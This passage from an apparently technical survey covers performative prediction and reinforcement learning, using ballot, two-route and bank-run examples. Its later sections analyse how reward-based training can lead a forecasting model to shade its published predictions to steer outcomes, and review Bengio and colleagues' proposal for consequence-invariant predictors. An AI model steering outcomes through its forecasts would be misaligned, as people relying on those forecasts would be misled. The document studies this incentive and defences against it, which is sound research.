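where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions to the occupancy measure.

In the two-route example, S is 1, γ and ε_p are 0, and ε_r is about 0.57, so the theorem requires λ above 13.6, although anything above 0.4 is enough. The difference matters because the penalty covers both routes, so a larger λ pulls the company closer to an even split.

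| What the company does | Share on route A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains with no penalty | alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| Retrains with penalty x²/2 | 0.278 | 0.577 |
| Retrains with a penalty on both shares, λ = 1 | 0.536 | 0.538 |
| Retrains with a penalty on both shares, λ = 13.6 | 0.504 | 0.549 |
| Sends the stable share | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Sends the optimal share | 0.3125 | 0.578 |

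With the penalty the theorem requires, the company sends almost exactly half its drivers each way and hardly uses the rewards. Longer horizons make this worse, because raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same sensitivities multiplies the required penalty by 10,000.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the penalised solution can fall short of the true optimum. For a suitable λ, the shortfall goes to zero as the sensitivities do, but the bound grows as fast as 1/(1 − γ)^(14/3), which is about 46,000 at γ = 0.9. They think a more careful analysis could improve the bound.

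The developer can also take one gradient step per deployment and then move to the nearest occupancy measure that the new transitions allow. This procedure converges too, but under a much stricter condition. With γ = 0.9 and ten states, ε_p must be below roughly one part in seven million.

### Learning from trips that drivers actually took

All of this assumes that the company can see the new environment exactly, but in practice it sees only the trips that its own policy produced. If it sent nobody down route A last month, its records can't show that the road is now empty and gives a reward of 1. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume *overlap*, meaning that the best policy in the changed environment never uses an action in a state more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. The penalty must then be at least twice as strong, and the number of samples per round grows with B² and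 with 1/δ⁴, where δ is the distance from the stable point that the developer will accept, so halving δ takes 16 times as much data.

In the experiments, a learner proposes each move of a figure trying to reach a goal on a small grid. Other agents can overrule a move by majority, though intervening slightly lowers their reward. These agents react to the learner's policy, so changing the policy changes the transitions. When they reacted smoothly, retraining converged if the penalty was strong enough. When they switched almost abruptly to their best response, retraining did not converge with the penalty strength λ set to 1. With limited data, the learner ended up in a neighbourhood of the stable point, which shrank as the number of recorded trajectories increased.

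The penalty in these results depends on the number of states, which can be enormous. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends retraining to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a limited set of features. The aim is a bound that scales with the number of features, because the number of states may be infinite. The penalised objective is no longer strongly convex, so the earlier proof fails, but a different argument shows that retraining still converges to a stable policy.

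### Environments that adjust gradually

Drivers take time to change their habits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each new environment as depending on both the previous environment and the deployed policy, much as the transition map makes each new distribution depend on the previous distribution and the deployed model.

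Slow reactions damp the swings, as with the travel forecasts. Suppose the crowding on route A moves only halfway each month towards the share the company sends there. Retraining without a penalty still doesn't settle, but the crowding now swings between one third and two thirds instead of between 0 and 1. With the penalty x²/2, each round leaves a tenth of the previous error, compared with eight tenths when drivers react immediately.

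Rank and colleagues compare the two schedules of Brown and colleagues, retraining every round and delayed retraining, with a new one called *mixed delayed repeated retraining*. As in delayed retraining, the company keeps each policy for several rounds, but it trains on data from all those rounds instead of only the last. This helps most when the environment has a long memory, because data from earlier rounds are still nearly up to date. By their formula, if each policy stays in place for three rounds, the mixed method needs about 57 percent as many samples per round as delayed retraining when the memory parameter is 0.5, and about 37 percent when it is 0.9.

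Both schedules that wait need fewer retrainings than the one that retrains every round. If the environment depends only weakly on the current policy, they also need a weaker penalty, which shifts the end point less. Brown and colleagues found that waiting usually takes longer, but the two findings are compatible because Brown and colleagues also counted elapsed rounds, while Rank and colleagues count only retrainings and samples. In Rank and colleagues' simulations, the mixed method converged fastest and found the best solutions of the three.

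### Stability when the response can jump

Every result so far requires the environment to respond smoothly. Farina and Perdomo removed that condition for prediction by letting the forecaster choose at random among her past models. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) finds that the same method works only partly for policies.

In a mixture of policies, the developer draws one policy at the start of each run, and the environment responds to the policy she drew. The mixture is *globally stable* if no single rival policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture produces. It is *locally stable* if no rival would earn more when its advantage in each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change to it would improve the reward if the environment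 stayed the same.

Local stability needs no condition on the environment at all. Mandal's method is based on *Hedge*, a standard online algorithm. In every state, it multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's long-run reward and with how often the policy visits the state, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After T rounds, the average of all the policies has a local stability gap of at most

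√(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. In the two-route example this guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 3,500 rounds. The shares drift from one half towards 0.625, so the company ends up with the stable policy and its average reward of 0.5.

Global stability can be impossible even for a mixture. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages, each with one safe action and one that sometimes ends the run. The only reward comes after the last stage. The environment has two forms that differ in which action is safe, and each policy is run in the form where it survives less often.

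Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action fails 20 percent of the time. A policy that tosses a coin at each stage survives each stage 90 percent of the time and all ten 35 percent of the time. No policy can do better than that in the environment it produces. A policy that always chooses the first action always survives in one form of the environment and survives 11 percent of the time in the other. If the two forms are equally common, it survives 55 percent of the time on average. Yet at any single stage the two actions look equally good on average, which is why the coin-tossing mixture is locally stable. Always choosing the same action does better over the ten stages because an action that is safe at one stage is safe at all of them.

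To get close to global stability, Mandal assumes that the transitions under every policy stay within a distance ε_P of some reference. The transitions may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way. A version of Hedge that ignores how often the policy visits each state then reaches a global gap of at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that shrinks as T grows.

This guarantee is weak when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the remaining gap could be as large as 9, when the highest possible total reward is 10. Mandal describes the gap as unavoidable and proves a lower bound, which is about 0.011 for the same numbers, but that bound applies only to an algorithm with a limited number of recorded runs, about 8,300 in a problem with 20 actions. The chain example gives a lower bound that holds however much data the developer has, but it is only about 0.00005.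 The true limit could therefore be anywhere between about 0.00005 and 9.

The paper is purely theoretical, and Mandal credits an AI model, Fable 5, with generating the chain and the example behind the other lower bound. His sampling methods assume that the developer can restart the environment from any state and action, which is easy in a simulator but hard with real drivers.

Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study several learners that share an environment in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*. They show that an equilibrium in which every policy is stable exists under a sensitivity assumption, and that independent policy-gradient learners come close to one. Their result covers *potential games*, where a single function tracks how much any player gains by switching policy. Mandal's local result extends to any number of players in any game, but his global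 result doesn't. He constructs a two-player game in which a locally stable mixture can fail to be globally stable even though the players' policies never change the rules.

### Reaching the optimal policy

Trial perturbations led the ballot forecaster towards 0.75, and they would also move the company from the stable share of 0.625 down towards the optimal 0.3125. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm for problems with many states.

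In each round, the algorithm makes small random changes to the current policy in pairs of opposite directions, and evaluates each changed policy in the environment that policy produces. The differences in reward give an estimate of the full slope, including the effect of the policy's influence on its environment. In each state, the algorithm then shifts some probability towards the action with the largest estimated slope, keeping every action's probability at or above a small minimum. This is a version of the *Frank-Wolfe* method, which always moves towards a corner of the set it searches.

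Trial and error could stop at a policy that no small change would improve but that is not the best one. To rule this out, Chen and Huang add an *entropy bonus* of strength λ, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices. They assume that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to changes in the policy, that their rates of response also change smoothly, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. They then calculate a number μ, which increases with λ and decreases with the sensitivity of the environment, provided that the transitions are not too sensitive. If μ is zero or more, any policy that no small change would improve is optimal, and their algorithm can get as close to such a policy as the developer likes. The number of policy evaluations grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the shortfall the developer will accept.

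The policy maximizes the reward plus the bonus, so the bonus shifts the end point just as the earlier penalties did. With λ = 0.5, the best share for route A becomes 0.417, which lowers the average reward from 0.578 to 0.569.

The algorithm was tested against repeated retraining in an artificial environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for each action is the policy's probability of choosing it. Both methods started from the uniform policy, which chooses every action equally often. This policy is stable, so retraining never changed it, while the algorithm found better policies. The test clearly shows that a stable policy need not be optimal, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare from other starting points.

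It also falls outside the theorem. The four actions are interchangeable, so at the uniform policy the slope is the same for every action, and by the theorem such a policy is optimal if μ is zero or more. Since the algorithm found better policies, μ must have been negative. The algorithm could leave the uniform policy because a Frank-Wolfe step stays the same size even when the estimated slope is almost zero.

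The method also needs many evaluations. The run had 401 rounds with 1,000 pairs of trial policies in each, which made about 800,000 evaluations, all computed exactly in simulation. A real company would have to deploy each trial policy, wait for people to react and then measure the result, so it could not use the method in its current form.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, avoid the trial deployments by calculating the influence. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if it did better than average. They prove that the full gradient contains two more terms: one for how the policy changes the rewards, and one for how it changes the probabilities of moving between states. In the two-route example the ordinary term is 0.5 − 0.8x and the reward term is −0.8x. At the stable share the first is zero and the second is −0.5, so an ordinary policy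 gradient that treats the crowding as fixed would stop there and theirs would carry on down. (If the crowding built up within the training episode, the ordinary gradient could pick up some of its cost as well.)

The transition term works like the influence estimate of Izzo and colleagues, but it uses each outcome's advantage instead of its loss. Like that estimate, it requires the developer to know how the environment responds. In their detailed analysis, Basu and colleagues assume that the transitions follow a particular formula and that rewards are linear in the policy's parameters.

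According to the abstract, the method converges to performatively optimal policies, but the theorems leave a fixed error. In the special case with the assumed formula, this error is R/(1 − γ), where rewards lie between −R and R. Total rewards lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the guarantee allows a shortfall of half that range. The paper suggests that some such error may be inherent to performative reinforcement learning. Chen and Huang's guarantee has no fixed error, but only when μ is zero or more.

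The experimental results look better than the guarantee. Over 1,000 rounds on a grid world with 20 random seeds, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. Repeated retraining stayed near 0, and the mixed delayed method of Rank and colleagues didn't improve notably. Repeated retraining settled almost at once, with successive occupancy measures differing by less than 10⁻¹⁴, while the new method's policies were still changing at the end, with differences of around 0.01. Basu and colleagues say the grid world is the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage would hold in an environment that a developer has to learn from real users.

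## Predicting the result when the outcome resolves inside one training episode

In the two-route example, the roads filled up between deployments, so the reward for a trip didn't include the crowding that the policy caused. The ballot forecaster's reward may include the effect of its report. If each training episode runs from Monday to Saturday and the vote is on Friday, the reward, which is the negative squared error, includes the report's full effect on the vote.

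### Two gradients from the same votes

A policy gradient needs a policy that tries more than one report. Let π(p) be the probability that the model publishes p, and let R(p) be the average reward when it does. The average reward per episode is

J = sum over p of π(p) × R(p).

Training changes π(p) but leaves R(p) alone, because R(p) depends only on how the town votes once p is public. The slope of J is therefore the sum of R(p) times the slope of π(p). Since the slope of π(p) equals π(p) times the slope of log π(p), this is an average over the reports that the model actually publishes:

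slope of J = average of (slope of log π(p)) × reward.

The developer can calculate this from the model's own probabilities and the recorded rewards, without knowing a or b. The same holds for an episode with several reports and responses. The episode's probability is a product of the model's probabilities and the town's, so its logarithm is a sum. The town's terms drop out of the slope because they don't contain the model's parameters.

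The town votes after seeing p, so the reward R(p) is minus the performative risk, and its slope includes the influence term. Izzo and colleagues had to supply b because they were estimating the influence of a single fixed report. Here the reports vary randomly, so b doesn't have to be supplied separately.

Suppose the model publishes 0.65 in half the towns and 0.75 in the other half.

| Report | Chance of passing | Average reward | Report minus chance |
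|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.645 | −0.2290 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | −0.2250 | 0.075 |

A reward-based gradient makes a report of 0.75 more likely, because that report earned 0.0040 more. An outcome-as-data gradient on the same votes lowers the reports, because they were too high by 0.04 on average. If both methods can keep adjusting the reports, the reward-based method settles around 0.75 and the outcome-as-data method settles at 0.643.

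Training described as "reinforcement learning" can still ignore the model's influence on the outcome. If a developer writes the reward as −(p − y)² and differentiates it with respect to p, holding y fixed, she gets the outcome-as-data gradient. A reward-based gradient also can't capture the influence if the votes took place before the model reported, because the report couldn't have affected them. Trained on records from towns that never saw a forecast, the model would learn to report 0.6, which is too low once published.

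### Holding the votes fixed, or the voters

We can write the vote as a small Markov decision process. The town starts in one state, the action is the report p, and the next state is "passed" with probability 0.45 + 0.3p. This transition function is the same for every policy, because voters react to the number published this week and not to the policy that produced it.

Chen and Huang note that conventional reinforcement learning is the special case of performative reinforcement learning in which transitions and rewards don't depend on the deployed policy. V(π, π′), the reward of policy π′ in the environment that π produces, then depends only on π′. Stability and optimality therefore both require that no other policy earns more, so the stable and optimal policies coincide. For the ballot, this policy always publishes 0.75.

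But the stable report in the earlier sections was 0.643. The results differ because the test for stability in performative prediction holds the votes fixed, while the test in reinforcement learning holds only the voters' habits fixed. To test 0.643 in performative prediction, the developer scores 0.75 on the votes that 0.643 produced, where it does worse than 0.643. In reinforcement learning, she publishes 0.75 in a similar town and lets people vote. Stability in reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy's reports are calibrated.

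Performative reinforcement learning goes beyond ordinary reinforcement learning when the environment reacts to the policy as a whole. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where a policy takes the first action with probability θ. The reward is ½ − εθ for the first action and ½ + εθ for the second. Under any given policy the second action's reward is at least as high, so an ordinary policy gradient reduces θ towards zero, where the average reward is ½. A policy with θ = ¼ would have a higher average reward, ½ + ε/8. Training can't discover this by comparing episodes run under the same policy, because θ is the same in all of them. The same problem would arise if voters reacted to a forecaster's reputation.

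### When only part of the influence arrives in time

An episode may end before a report has had its full effect. Let e, the *influence inside the scored window*, be the part of a report's effect on outcomes that changes a score credited to that report. In the Monday-to-Saturday episode, e equals b. If the algorithm scores the report only on votes the report couldn't affect, e is zero.

The yearly ballot with memory, in which a third of the towns repeat their last result, falls in between. Suppose the model can't see last year's result, has published the same p for years, and gets credit for each report only from that year's vote. A slightly higher report raises this year's chance at a rate of ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.2. The remaining 0.1 arrives in later years, through towns that repeat their results, and affects only the scores of later reports. The slope of the loss is therefore

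2(p − q) + e(1 − 2p), with q = a + bp.

Setting it to zero gives

p = (a − e/2) / (1 − b − e).

This is 0.643 for e = 0, 0.70 for e = 0.2 and 0.75 for e = 0.3. The formula is an original calculation for the ballot example, not a published theorem. It combines Brown and colleagues' transition map with the policy gradient and assumes a straight-line response and b + e below 1. It also covers a reputation effect in which voters respond with a slope of 0.2 to the current report and 0.1 to the number the forecaster usually publishes.

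The algorithm may also credit a report with later years' scores, reduced by a discount factor k for each year. If a share w of the towns respond each year, a higher report raises the chance at a rate of wb in the first year, wb(1 − w) in the second, wb(1 − w)² in the third, and so on. Discounting and adding these gives

e = wb / (1 − k(1 − w)).

With k = 0.9 and w = ⅔, e is 0.286 and the report is 0.741. The table, also an original calculation, gives the end point for several ways of assigning credit.

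| Scores credited to each report | e | Report | Chance of passing | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that the report can affect | 0 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0 |
| The same year's score | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.040 |
| The same year's and later scores, k = 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.717 | 0.665 | 0.052 |
| The same year's and later scores, k = 0.9 | 0.286 | 0.741 | 0.672 | 0.069 |
| All later scores in full | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.075 |

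Setting the discount factor to zero does not remove the incentive, even though the model then gains nothing from future rewards. The report falls only to 0.70, and more than half of the calibration gap remains, because most of the influence occurs before the report is scored.

A prediction's early and settled influence on the outcome can have opposite signs. Suppose voters rally to the predicted winner in the first year, with a slope of 0.2, but later turn against that candidate, so that the settled response to a report p is 0.75 − 0.3p. Training on the first year's score alone gives a report of 0.591, which is above the calibrated report of 0.577, while the report with the lowest long-run loss is below it, at 0.5625. The trained model's long-run loss is 0.2450, against 0.2441 for the calibrated report.

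### Would training find the incentive?

The average reward for 0.75 is only 0.0046 higher than for 0.643, and individual rewards vary far more than that. A report of 0.75 earns −0.0625 if the measure passes and −0.5625 if it fails. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference from the rewards, a developer would need about 27,000 episodes at each report. With the 14,000 towns per model in the earlier selection example, the developer would detect it only about half the time. By contrast, about 300 episodes at 0.75 are enough to show that the measure passes less often than forecast.

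The number falls steeply as influence grows. In this table a forecast of 0.5 always gives a chance of 0.6.

| Slope b | Calibrated report | Highest-scoring report | Difference in average reward | Episodes needed at each report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.625 | 0.00015 | about 8.8 million |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.0010 | about 290,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.0046 | about 27,000 |
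| 0.4 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.022 | about 2,900 |

A gradient method can learn from differences in reward too small to be statistically significant, because small updates add up over many episodes. How quickly they add up depends on how widely the model explores. If it picks between reports of 0.593 and 0.693 at random with equal probability, a developer needs about 4,400 episodes at each report to see that the higher one earns more reward. With reports of 0.543 and 0.743, about 1,400 are enough. But the wider spread lowers reward by 0.004 per episode, nearly as much as the 0.0046 that training could add. If exploration narrows as training goes on, the report could stall well short of 0.75.

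A model that reports 0.6 when the chance is 0.8 loses 0.04, almost nine times as much as a calibrated forecaster loses by not exploiting its influence. Training would presumably fix that kind of error long before it visibly affected the shading.

The votes carry more information about influence than the rewards do. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare performative prediction to a *bandit* problem, in which a learner tries options and sees only the reward from each, but they add that a developer here also sees the data that each deployment produces. Publishing 0.75 instead of 0.643 raises the pass rate by 3.2 percentage points. Detecting that change from the votes takes about 3,400 towns at each report, an eighth as many as detecting the influence from rewards. So a developer, or a model that can estimate the response from voting records, could discover the influence much sooner than from rewards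 alone.

When the response is curved, the starting point matters as well. In the bank run example, the average loss is highest at a report of about 0.52 and falls on both sides. Suppose the newspaper's model starts at 0.55 and takes small steps. Repeated retraining would lower its report to 0.1, but a reward-based gradient would raise it to 1, which announces that a run is certain. If the model started at 0.5, the reward-based gradient would lower the report to about 0.03 and leave it there, even though a report of 1 scores better.

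Chen and Huang's theorem suggests that wider exploration removes this trap. When the environment doesn't depend on the policy, the sensitivity terms in their number μ vanish and μ is positive. Any policy that no small change would improve is then optimal for the reward plus the entropy bonus. The theorem applies to a model that adjusts a separate probability for every possible report, not to one that moves a single number up and down. The first kind of model still occasionally gives reports near 1 and gradually learns that they earn the most reward, though the depositors would be better off if it stayed stuck.

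### Does scoring a published prediction reward self-fulfilling prophecy?

The Alignment Forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a common worry about systems that only answer questions, which is that evaluating them on predictive accuracy gives them an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable.

This is right about the scores for the ballot, but it doesn't hold for every way of training on them. The outcome has to respond to the report, and the response has to reach a score that the algorithm credits to that report. The algorithm also has to include the response when it assigns that credit, either through a reward-based gradient or by selecting among whole models. Finally, the response has to change how predictable the outcome is, which it didn't for the travel-time app. A model that publishes every forecast and learns from the results as data meets the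 first and last of these conditions, yet it ends at 0.643, which is accurate.

The best-scoring forecast in the ballot example overstates the measure's chances, so "self-fulfilling" is also a poor name for the forecasts that earn the most reward. The self-fulfilling forecasts are the calibrated ones, and in the bank run example retraining can settle at one of them, 0.9. A developer who removes the influence term therefore removes the pressure to choose predictable outcomes, but retraining can still lead to a forecast that causes a bank run.

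In the extreme case, the event happens with exactly the probability the model reports, so q(p) = p. The outcome-as-data gradient then averages zero at every report, so the final forecast depends on where training started and on noise. A reward-based gradient pushes the report towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

### What a network learns from the reward

These results show which way training pushes a report, but not what a network computes to produce it. Two networks might both publish 0.75 for the ballot, one because it exaggerates any forecast above one half, and the other because it predicts how voters will react to each possible report and picks the one with the best expected score. Both earn the same reward on the ballot, so that reward can't favour either.

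The two networks differ on other questions. On a question that no forecast can affect, only the first network still exaggerates. On the bank run, the second would predict a run with certainty. The second network is more worrying, but it is also better calibrated on ordinary questions, so it would do better on a test that used only those.

Mixing questions whose outcomes the report influences with questions whose outcomes are fixed in advance creates a small reward for telling them apart. Suppose half the training questions are ballots, which the report influences, and half have a fixed chance of 0.643. A network that can't distinguish them does best by reporting about 0.673 on both. A network that can distinguish them reports 0.75 on the ballots and 0.643 on the rest, and scores about 0.0016 more per question. This advantage would be larger if the influence were stronger.

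People who work on AI safety disagree about how much careful credit assignment can achieve. Some hold that a model has no reason to steer the outcome if its developer never lets a published output affect the labels that output is trained on. A common reply is that a very capable model could work out from general knowledge that some forecasts bring themselves about, even if training never rewarded such a forecast. That seems correct, but a model can know about an effect without using it. Under outcome-as-data training, the observed votes push a model that shades its ballot report to 0.75 back towards 0.643. The reply is stronger for questions with several calibrated answers, where accuracy doesn't settle which one to give, and for situations unlike any in training.

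### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for training without such incentives. It describes Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset distinguishes facts from claims, so it records a newspaper's statement that a bank is sound as something the newspaper wrote.

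The central requirement is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers. This rules out the reward-based gradient of the Monday-to-Saturday episode. It also rules out choosing among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment, the kind of selection that favoured the forecaster publishing 0.70.

The predictor still has to account for how publishing a prediction affects the outcome. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer the question "what is the chance of this event if the system publishes p?" They treat publication as an outside action, so learning p changes the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then looks for a value of p that matches the predictor's answer when p is published. For the ballot, the predictor would answer 0.45 + 0.3p, so the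 scaffold would solve p = 0.45 + 0.3p and publish 0.643. In the notation above, e is zero.

This division of labour matters most when there is more than one calibrated report. In the bank run example the scaffold would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and it must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, a rule that prefers the lowest predicted risk of harm would select 0.1. When no calibrated report exists, the scaffold may publish one that comes close. In the health-office example, a report of 0.50 leaves the office idle and misses the resulting chance by 0.30. A report of 0.51 misses by 0.31, but it leads the office to step in and prevent most of the outbreaks. The audited rule would therefore matter much more than the 0.01 difference in accuracy.

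LawZero, the organisation Bengio and several of his co-authors belong to, describes the predictor as having no incentive to influence the consequences of its predictions. This fairly describes the training signal if the requirements hold. But the deployed system does choose between outcomes, through a scaffold whose rules refer to consequences. The advantage of this design is that the choice is written down where people can inspect it.

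Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, as *consequence-invariance*. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Their example is a point that moves one step left or right at a time, where any forecast that gives a step to the right a probability between ¼ and ¾ comes true. A forecaster could steer the point towards a chosen place and remain perfectly calibrated. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer it towards a place on the right, because it would have to pull equally hard to the left at the mirror-image position. It could still pull the point towards the centre, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

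The response is difficult to learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose past forecasters were always calibrated, so that measures passed 60 percent of the time after forecasts of 0.6 and 70 percent after forecasts of 0.7. These records are equally consistent with a town where forecasts have no effect and a town where b is 0.3. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. If the predictor still underestimated the influence, it would probably make only a modest error, such as publishing 0.6 when 0.643 was right, and nothing would push it towards steering.

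Deployment can also have effects across training runs. The design allows developers to add the observed consequences of old predictions to a larger dataset for a later run. This is close to repeated retraining, so the earlier results suggest that it leads to a calibrated report when outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions. But a company that kept whichever product line had forecast best in the field would bring back the selection that the requirement forbids within a run. Competition between companies could do the same without anyone deciding on it.

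Another objection, which Bengio and colleagues raise themselves, is that a network could develop goals of its own even though the training objective doesn't reward them. Their answer is a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous if deploying it, with a safety check that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if we assume C is finite, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

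The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In the example given, a chatbot's safety filter has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small mainly because the example does assume it, and a single cause can produce many errors at once. The ballot model overstates the chance in 10,000 towns by changing one number, and a general tendency to underrate the risk of long conversations could cause all 10,000 misjudgments. Training might remove such a tendency because it would raise the loss, but the size of R would then depend on how often networks acquire tendencies of that kind.

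Nobody can currently compute C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. This could show that R is large but couldn't prove that it is small. They also say that outside observers would find it hard to certify consequence-invariance from a model's behaviour alone.

The remaining doubts are practical. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice than on paper. They also fear it will arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. The 2026 paper is theoretical. It sets requirements for separating facts from claims in the data but gives no finished algorithm, and its accuracy results hold only in the limit of ample data and computation.

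## Measuring influence and testing trained predictors for it

The calculations so far assumed we knew how voters respond. A developer usually has to measure this response, and she should do so before testing her predictor. Without the slope b, she doesn't know that 0.643 is the calibrated report, so she can't tell a model that accounts for its influence from one that exploits it.

### Publishing numbers at random

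Suppose the ballot forecaster tosses a coin for each town to decide whether to publish 0.5 or 0.9. The measure passes 60 percent of the time after the lower forecast and 72 percent after the higher one. With about 240 towns in each group, she has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. She needs the coin because if she gave the higher forecast to towns that seemed keener on the measure, their higher pass rate would look like an effect of the forecast.

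An experiment of this size can detect the slope but estimates it imprecisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for b would run from about 0.09 to 0.51. If the overall pass rate in the experiment is right, the calibrated report then lies between 0.62 and 0.66, but the highest-scoring report could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. A few hundred towns are therefore enough if the goal is only an accurate forecast. Estimating the slope to within 0.05 would take about 4,200 towns in each group.

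With only two groups, she also can't tell whether the response is linear. In the bank run example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true, so an experiment with only those two would suggest that every forecast does. She needs to test at least three forecast values, and if earlier forecasts still affect outcomes, she also has to keep each town's forecast fixed for several rounds.

The drawback is that she knowingly publishes bad forecasts. A report of 0.9 overstates the measure's chances by 18 percentage points. Lenders would also face a legal obstacle. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which the rules for lenders don't currently permit.

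### When old records are enough

The developer might instead try to learn how forecasts affect outcomes from records of past forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when this is possible. The method uses those records to fit a second model that predicts a person's outcome from their features and the forecast they received. If the fit is right, the developer can enter a different forecast to predict what would have happened.

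The records need to include the published forecasts, because a model trained only on features and outcomes will mispredict outcomes under a new forecaster. Its error will be the strength of the influence times the difference between the old and new forecasts. For the ballot measure, where the strength is 0.3, if the old forecaster published 0.6 and the new one publishes 0.75, the error is 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 percentage points.

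Having the forecasts is still not always enough to measure their effect. Suppose the chance of passing is 0.35x + 0.3 × forecast, where x is a score for local support, and the old forecaster always published the calibrated 0.5x. Then the chance was always 0.5x, and the records would look the same in a town where forecasts had no effect, as with the always-calibrated forecasters in the last section. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that the effect can't be recovered from the records of any forecaster that is a fixed function of the features, unless the developer can make further assumptions. They give three situations in which she can recover it.

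- **Random forecasts.** Some systems add noise to their outputs to protect privacy, so similar people receive different forecasts. The records then answer questions about any forecast that the old system might have given.
- **A forecaster more complicated than the world.** If the old forecaster had published 0.5x plus a small multiple of x², only the true weights, 0.35 and 0.3, would fit. But this works only if local support really does affect the vote in a straight line, which the same records can't confirm.
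- **Rounded forecasts.** If the forecaster rounds to the nearest ten points, two towns with almost identical support can receive 0.6 and 0.7. Any jump in the pass rate at the cut-off is the effect of the forecast. For the ballot measure the jump is three percentage points, so she would need about 4,000 towns on each side, all close to the cut-off.

The last two also require the effect of the forecast to add to the effect of the features, without the two interacting.

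The tests used 200,000 census income records with a simulated influence. When the old forecaster was a linear model, the second model attributed the outcome entirely to the forecast and did worse than a model that ignored forecasts. When the researchers added noise, squared terms or rounding to the old forecaster, the second model did as well as one trained directly on the new forecaster's data. A little noise was enough, which is encouraging for companies that can't randomise heavily, but real data would break some of the assumptions. For example, the method assumes that a forecast about one person affects only that person, but voters talk to each other. The researchers also observe that public datasets rarely include the forecasts.

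### Auditing calibration on published forecasts

Once the predictor is in use, the developer can compare its reports with the outcomes. If a forecaster publishes 0.75, about 300 towns are enough to detect a gap of 0.075 between that report and the observed frequency.

Tests of a trained predictor must use outcomes from towns that saw the forecast. The usual test on past questions misleads in both directions. In towns that never saw a forecast, a model that reports 0.6 looks perfect and one that reports 0.643 looks about four points too high, but only the second is right once its forecast is published.

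An auditor should also calculate the pass rate separately for each reported probability. In towns that lean against the measure by the same amount, the highest-scoring report is 0.25 and the measure passes 32.5 percent of the time. If half the towns lean against the measure and half lean toward it by that amount, the average report and the average pass rate are both 0.5. An auditor who pooled the towns would find no gap, although every forecast is off by 7.5 points.

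A forecast can pass a calibration audit even when it helps cause the outcome it predicts. One of the two main cases in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) is a job centre that predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time, and where some officials want to withhold training from those at highest risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of a certain group stay unemployed without training and 50 percent with it, and that the centre refuses training to anyone whose forecast is above 0.7. If the forecast for the group is 0.8, they get no training and 80 percent stay unemployed, whereas if it is 0.5, they are trained and 50 percent stay unemployed. The calibration gap is zero in both cases, so both forecasts would pass a calibration audit of any size, although the first leaves 30 more people in every hundred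 without a job.

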